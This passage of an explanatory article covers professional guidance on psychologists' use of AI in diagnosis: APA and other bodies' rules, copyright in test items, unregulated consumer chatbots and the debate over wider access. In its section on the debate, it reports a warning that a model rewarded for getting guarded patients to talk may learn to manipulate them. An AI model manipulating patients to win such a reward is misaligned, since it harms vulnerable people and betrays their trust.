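The main American guidance comes from the American Psychological Association. Its *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) makes psychologists responsible for patients' safety and privacy and for their own competence with the tools. According to a summary by Videra Health, a company in the field, psychologists should tell patients when and how they use AI, check its output for accuracy, and favour tools that developers have tested on diverse groups. The association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) helps psychologists evaluate a product, but the association endorses no product and accepts no responsibility for the results. The association was still revising its binding ethics code in August 2026, when its *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a session on the current draft.

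Other bodies take a similar position. The Australian Psychological Society tells its members that AI must not replace clinical judgement and that they remain fully responsible for anything it produces. The Canadian Psychological Association's *Policy Statement* followed in April 2026. ASPPB, the association of North American licensing boards, also raises the question of responsibility with psychologists in *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*. The 1986 guidelines, by contrast, advised users to overrule a statistical system only for compelling reasons. The newer caution makes sense for LLMs because they do not come with a table of outcomes that would justify such deference.

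Psychologists have to protect test questions as well as patients, because future patients could prepare their answers if the questions became public. Courts upheld copyright in the MMPI's questions in the 1980s, so a psychologist who pastes them into a chatbot may infringe the publisher's rights even after removing every detail about the patient. Entering only the scores avoids most of this problem.

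These rules cover professionals but not people who consult a chatbot on their own. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey in which more than three-quarters of psychologists said that patients talked about AI in therapy, and finding a diagnosis was one of the uses they described. Prinstein (2025) testified to the US Senate for the association that chatbots sold directly to consumers were unregulated, and asked Congress to act. Schmidgall and colleagues state that no regulator has cleared their interviewer for clinical use.

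### The argument over wider use

Supporters of wider use point to the shortage of care. Schmidgall and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment, and that even in rich countries fewer than one in five people with major depression get minimally adequate care. Video appointments do not solve this, because they take as much of a psychiatrist's time as a visit. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) similarly says chatbots appeal to people because there are too few providers, many do not accept insurance, and a chatbot is cheap and always available. Supporters add that everyone assessed by computer gets the same questions, while psychiatrists often disagree with one another. Prinstein, though critical of consumer products, also expects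 AI to make diagnosis more precise and to relieve clinicians of paperwork.

Opponents worry about the effects on judgement and responsibility. The Australian society says clinicians may come to rely on a tool that suggests next steps, which narrows their thinking and gives generic advice false authority. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy objects that a model can have all of a patient's words and still have "nothing at stake in what happens next". This objection is stronger for therapy, which depends on a relationship, than for diagnosis, where Goldberg's formula was more accurate than psychologists even though it had no stake in the outcome and they did. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to talk may learn to manipulate them.

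The case for access is strongest where the alternative is no assessment at all, as it was for many of the Mayo Clinic's patients in the 1960s. But their reports went to a physician who was already treating them. If a chatbot tells a person in a district without a psychiatrist that she probably has bipolar disorder, she still has no treatment, and nobody is there to correct the diagnosis if it is wrong. The places with the fewest clinicians also tend to be those whose languages and customs the tests have covered least, so an intake system for them would need a trial there, with local clinicians to see the patients afterwards.
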